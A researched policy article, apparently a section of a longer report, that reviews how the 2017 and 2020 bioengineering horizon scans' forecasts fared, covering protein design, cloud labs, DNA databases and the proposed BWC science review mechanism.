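The guidance draws on interviews and a workshop with CSER researchers. Its main point is that academics too often think about policy only after they have published. Rios Rojas and colleagues want them to consider it when choosing the question and designing the study, and suggest that people who might use the results take part in the expert elicitation. Wintle's group had deliberately left policy-makers out in 2016, and Kemp's group later admitted to having too few.

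Much of the remaining advice is practical. Researchers should offer concrete recommendations without jargon and state how uncertain their numbers are. When they ask for more money for one cause, they should say what could receive less. They should spend time with a few committed members of parliament, who are more useful than a larger number of lukewarm ones. The advice is plausible, but it rests on one centre's account of its own work, not all of which succeeded. The bill on future generations that CSER helped draft passed the House of Lords but ran out of time before passing the Commons.

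While at CSER, Rios Rojas also gave the opening talk at a BWC webinar on reviewing science and technology, according to a notice from NACOSTI, Kenya's national science commission. By April 2024 she was working for the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves its member states. That month, in *The role of scientific advice in multilateral disarmament* (Rios Rojas, 2024), she compared how different weapons treaties get scientific advice.

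One of her examples came from the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, whose scientific advisory board can set up temporary working groups with outside experts. One such group, on toxins of biological origin, had two years to answer seven questions from the organisation's head, including which toxins mattered most for investigating alleged attacks. This is almost the reverse of a horizon scan, in which the experts choose the subjects and nobody in particular has requested the results. For the BWC, her slides list the meetings where scientific advice had already come up and present a review mechanism as a future possibility. They end with an unattributed quotation suggesting that states first need to agree on why they want a review, who it is for and how they will use the results.

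She made a similar case to scientists at a course in Trieste for 18 early-career researchers from low- and middle-income countries. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Biosecurity*, she said that researchers need to understand global and local priorities to see how their work fits in.

### The proposed science review for the BWC

The BWC has no standing body to follow scientific developments. In 2022 its member states set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with science and technology as one of seven topics. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the plan that has emerged would combine an open-ended body for broad participation with a smaller reporting committee.

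In August 2026 UNIDIR and Rios Rojas's unit held a meeting on how to design the mechanism. Speakers agreed that it should only advise, and several drew on the experience of existing scientific boards. One suggestion was to record disagreements in the final report. That would avoid a weakness of the horizon scans, in which an average score can hide a split panel.

States made progress on the text that month. CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the talks, noted that they agreed the mechanism could create time-limited working groups, but put off a dispute about consensus that affects the appointment of its officers. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they also settled the wording on the topics for review and on how to fill vacancies on the reporting committee. Pakistan led the talks on the science text. Rios Rojas's unit supports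 such negotiations, but the states make the decisions, and these accounts do not link her or the bioengineering scans to the mechanism's design.

The mechanism is part of a package, so it could still fail because of disputes that have little to do with science. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as one of the most contested parts. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers. By the end of August, the support unit had marked 93.5 per cent of the whole draft either green, meaning agreed, or yellow, and five days of negotiation remained in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The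 working group is due to report to the treaty's next review conference in 2027.

On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group in a video message that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess scientific and technological developments (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

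## Which of the flagged issues came about (2017–2026)

The scans contain few firm predictions to check. Counting from publication, the 2020 scan's under-5-year period ended in May 2025, and its 5–10-year period runs to May 2030. If an issue was placed more than 10 years away, that timing can so far be proved wrong only if the issue has already arrived.

Kemp and colleagues also describe the bands in two ways. In the text, a band is the period in which an issue should be "most relevant", but in the caption of their table it is the "likely timeline for realisation". Realisation is a much harder test. Philanthropic funding of bioscience was already relevant when the paper came out, but it is hard to say what would count as its realisation. Several other issues were also well under way when the panel scored them, so it is easy to count them as correct predictions. It is more informative to ask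 what changed after 2020 and whether the change resembled what the panel described.

### Protein design

The panel's most accurate forecast was probably *function-based design in protein engineering*, which it placed in the under-5-year band. In 2020, designing a protein for a chosen function was still laborious. Kemp and colleagues thought that machine learning, which was getting better at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, could remove the obstacles and bring "a potential revolution". They expected new industrial catalysts and medicines.

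Six months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made structure prediction accurate enough for routine use. The 2024 chemistry Nobel went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024). *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a 2025 review, describes small designed proteins that neutralised snake venom toxins and kept all the treated mice alive.

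By 2026 general-purpose AI models could run much of the design process. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which the company's Claude models used existing specialist software to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Claude succeeded against 14 of the targets. Depending on the set-up, 23 to 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. None of its 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind.

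This issue came about when expected. The more ambitious promises remain unmet, such as a catalyst for any desired organic reaction. Binding is also only an early step in developing a drug.

*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) explains why the panel's concern about new toxins has grown. A designed protein may act like a known toxin without closely resembling its sequence, so safety checks that look for similar sequences can miss it. The paper describes this risk but does not report an incident.

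Wintle's group nearly made this point in 2017, in its issue on taxonomy. In *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) suggest much the same for DNA orders, which they would screen by structure and function as well as by name and sequence.

### Cloud laboratories

Kemp and colleagues expected outsourcing to automated "cloud labs" to become more common within five years. They also found a lack of guidelines for labs that run experiments without knowing their purpose.

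The guidelines are still lacking, but cloud labs have spread more slowly than the write-up implies. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to inflated counts. It proposes safeguards much like those that would have made sense in 2020: screening requests for hazards, checking who the customers are, and setting common standards so that people can't switch to a laxer supplier.

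Automation itself has moved faster. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes labs where robots and AI work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published AutoDNA, a lab in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments.

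Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the lab, prepared the chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and the study did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work with such a system. Turner is concerned that although somebody still has to supply the expertise, it no longer has to be the user.

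This changes the problem that Kemp and colleagues described, because the customer may now be an AI agent several steps removed from any person's purpose. Luhachack and colleagues suggest requiring human approval before an agent can order materials or send jobs to a cloud lab, and keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected.

Binding rules still lag behind, at least in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, no single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity, and enforceable penalties come mainly from a programme limited to certain agents and toxins. The White House released a policy on high-risk life-science research in July 2026. This issue partly came about. The panel was right that oversight was weak, but it expected outsourcing to spread faster than it did.

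### DNA databases

The panel worried mostly about governments' use of DNA databases. Kemp and colleagues noted that China had collected blood samples from Uighurs, and that the FBI had been allowed to compare crime-scene DNA with over two million profiles in a consumer database without the customers' consent. Both had already happened, so the forward-looking part of the issue was the call for national and international regulation.

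The best-known events since then involve 23andMe, which sells genetic tests. In 2023 hackers obtained data on about 6.9 million of its customers. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, which raised the question of who might buy the genetic data of some 15 million people. A non-profit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the company that summer. Kemp and colleagues had listed insecure cloud storage as the lesser worry and had not mentioned insolvency.

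In April 2025, within the time band, a US Justice Department rule took effect that limits transfers of bulk personal data, including human genetic data, to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule is aimed at foreign governments and does little about searches by domestic police, which were half of the panel's concern. The panel also wanted international action, and this rule is only one country's. This issue, too, seems to have partly come about.

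### Issues due between 2025 and 2030

Less than a third of the second band has passed, so an issue in that band that has not come about cannot yet count as a miss.

*Agricultural gene drives* are the furthest from use of the four issues considered here. Kemp and colleagues worried that a pesticide company might use a gene drive to make pests vulnerable to its chemicals again, rather than to make them sterile. They also feared that someone acting alone might release a drive with no way to recall it. As of 2025, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild, for farming or against disease, so neither fear had been tested.

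The panel expected *engineered phage therapy* to offer personalised treatments against resistant bacteria, probably as a last resort, partly because doctors would have to identify each infection first. By 2025 engineered phages had reached mid-stage clinical trials, but no American or European regulator had approved one. Phage design has advanced faster than treatment. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published in June 2026, notes that researchers have generated new phage genomes with the help of AI models trained on genetic sequences, and that this raised concerns about applying similar methods to more dangerous viruses. The 2020 write-up did not mention this kind of security concern.

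*Edible vaccines* would be cheap to make and need no injection, but they have to survive the gut. The Canadian company Medicago came closest to success. Wintle's group had praised it in 2017 for making ten million doses of flu vaccine in plants within a month. Canada approved Medicago's plant-made COVID-19 vaccine in February 2022, and Medicago's owner closed the company a year later. That vaccine was injected, so it counts towards the 2017 issue on making vaccines in plants, not the narrower 2020 issue on edible vaccines.

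*Personalised medicine such as cell therapies* has clearly come about, although it was already under way when the panel flagged it. By the panel's own figures, personalised treatments made up 42 per cent of new American drug approvals in 2018. In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, made from the patient's own blood stem cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his particular mutation. Kemp and colleagues had warned about cost and unequal access, and Casgevy's American list price is $2.2 million.

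### Pig organs and neurochemistry

The panel placed replacement organs from engineered pigs more than 10 years away, or after May 2030. Surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, and he survived for two months. In March 2024 a team in Boston gave a man a kidney from a pig whose dormant viruses had been inactivated by gene editing, the advance Kemp and colleagues had singled out. American regulators cleared a formal trial of pig kidneys in 2025.

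The panel was right about the direction and probably too cautious about the timing. How cautious depends on whether the band refers to the first transplants or to normal treatment. The first transplants came eight years ahead of it, but these organs could still become a normal treatment in the 2030s. The panel's questions about how long they last and how well the immune system tolerates them were still open when the trial began.

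*Malicious use of advanced neurochemistry* is much harder to judge. Kemp and colleagues imagined governments using drugs to make people more submissive or to stir up resentment in a target population. They thought police use of such chemicals could weaken the ban on chemical weapons. In December 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by vote that the treaty does not allow law enforcement to use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

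That decision addressed one of the panel's concerns within two years, but the panel deserves little credit for it, because Australia and other states had been pressing for such a step well before the scan. The decision was mainly a response to sedating agents, which Kemp and colleagues describe as the older kind. Covert use of the subtler drugs would be difficult to detect, so a lack of known cases in 2030 would not show whether the warning was justified.

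### Two issues from 2017

The 2017 scan has had longer to prove itself. Wintle and colleagues put *human genome editing* in the under-5-year band, and the test came after one year. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. (The 2020 paper misdates this to late 2019, and Kemp and colleagues corrected the year in the 2024 reprint.)

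The panel was clearly right about the subject and the timing, but not about the circumstances. It had emphasised wealthy parents and ambitious states, whereas He Jiankui was a scientist who said he wanted to protect the children from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019.

The 2017 scan placed *Platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics* in the over-10-year band, which begins in November 2027. The need arose in early 2020. In May of that year, Kemp and colleagues noted that many COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms developed for other diseases, such as influenza and Ebola. By December, regulators had authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines. The issue therefore came about roughly seven years before the start of its band.

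Wintle and colleagues also warned that platforms would do little for people without basic health care, which anticipated the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. But their examples of platforms were standardised flu vaccines and antibodies grown in plants, and they did not mention messenger RNA.

The error in timing matters because a health ministry that used the bands to decide what to read first would have left this issue until last. As Wintle's group defined relevance, a pandemic platform becomes relevant as soon as a pandemic starts, and nobody can predict when that will be.

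### What the 2020 list lacked

The 2020 panel met about two months before doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with a new kind of pneumonia, and none of its twenty issues is about pandemics. The omission is less of a failure than it seems, because the organisers had asked for novel issues and the danger of a pandemic was already well known. Pandemic platforms had also been on the previous list. Still, the omission shows how little a horizon scan can help a government identify its most urgent risks.

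A more interesting omission is that Kemp and colleagues never treat artificial intelligence as something that could itself help a person to misuse biology. They mention machine learning as a tool for predicting protein structures, searching for drugs and analysing genomes. They also discuss AI among the technologies converging with bioengineering, and suggest studying the two fields together in future.

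The 2017 list came closer. In its issue on automated tools, placed 5–10 years away, Wintle's group expected AI software to design and analyse experiments that technicians or robots would carry out, and the need for specialist skills to fall. AutoDNA fits this description well and appeared within the predicted period. However, the group presented the change mainly as an opportunity for countries with less biotechnology of their own.

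The final list left out AI-assisted misuse. That was understandable in 2019, when the best public language models could barely write a coherent one-page story, but the devil's advocates were there to raise such speculative ideas.

By 2026 the use of AI in biology was a central concern in biosecurity. In August Anthropic was withholding protein design and other dual-use biology from general users of Claude Fable 5, its most capable model at the time, while it worked on a programme to give vetted scientists access. Each company decides whether to adopt such safeguards. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls them useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure, and notes that American rules on screening DNA orders do not bind every private supplier. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, add that guardrails are hard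 to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave.

There is some disagreement about how much AI adds to the danger. Luhachack and colleagues report that a 2025 study by the US National Academies found that AI helps most with ideas and design, while laboratory testing remains a major bottleneck. If so, the panel's issue on cloud labs was more central to the problem than it seemed in 2020, because automated labs could ease that bottleneck.

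The focus on misuse may in turn have led people to overlook accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate harm and paid too little attention to accidents, which could become more common as more people attempt more ambitious experiments. The 2020 list also has no separate entry for laboratory accidents.

### The missing third scan

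Kemp and colleagues intended to repeat the scan every three years, which would have meant new editions in about 2023 and 2026. No third edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. This does not seem to be due to a lack of interest in the first two, since according to CSER, its researchers presented the 2017 results to a meeting of BWC member states that year and to the scientific advisers of the chemical weapons treaty in 2018.

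Other organisations have continued to scan the field. In *Signals and sensemaking*, Haynes Agoro (2025) names AI in engineering biology as one of three main themes from a year of scanning at Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The second bioengineering scan left this subject out, but a third would almost certainly have had to consider it.

No one seems to have published a systematic review of how accurate the two scans were, though Kemp and colleagues suggested pairing future updates with such reviews. Apart from gene editing and pandemic platforms, the only 2017 issues they identified as more prominent by 2020 were military funding, which had continued, and enhanced photosynthesis, which had raised plant growth by about 20 per cent in a field trial. They did not list any issues that had failed to develop.

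The conservation scanners' *Ten Years On* offers a model for reviewing the 2017 list, which will be ten years old in November 2027. A bioengineering review could be more rigorous because the long list was published, so independent judges could assess all 83 issues without knowing which twenty were chosen. If those twenty had turned out to matter no more than the other 63, the scoring and the workshop would have added little to the participants' first suggestions.
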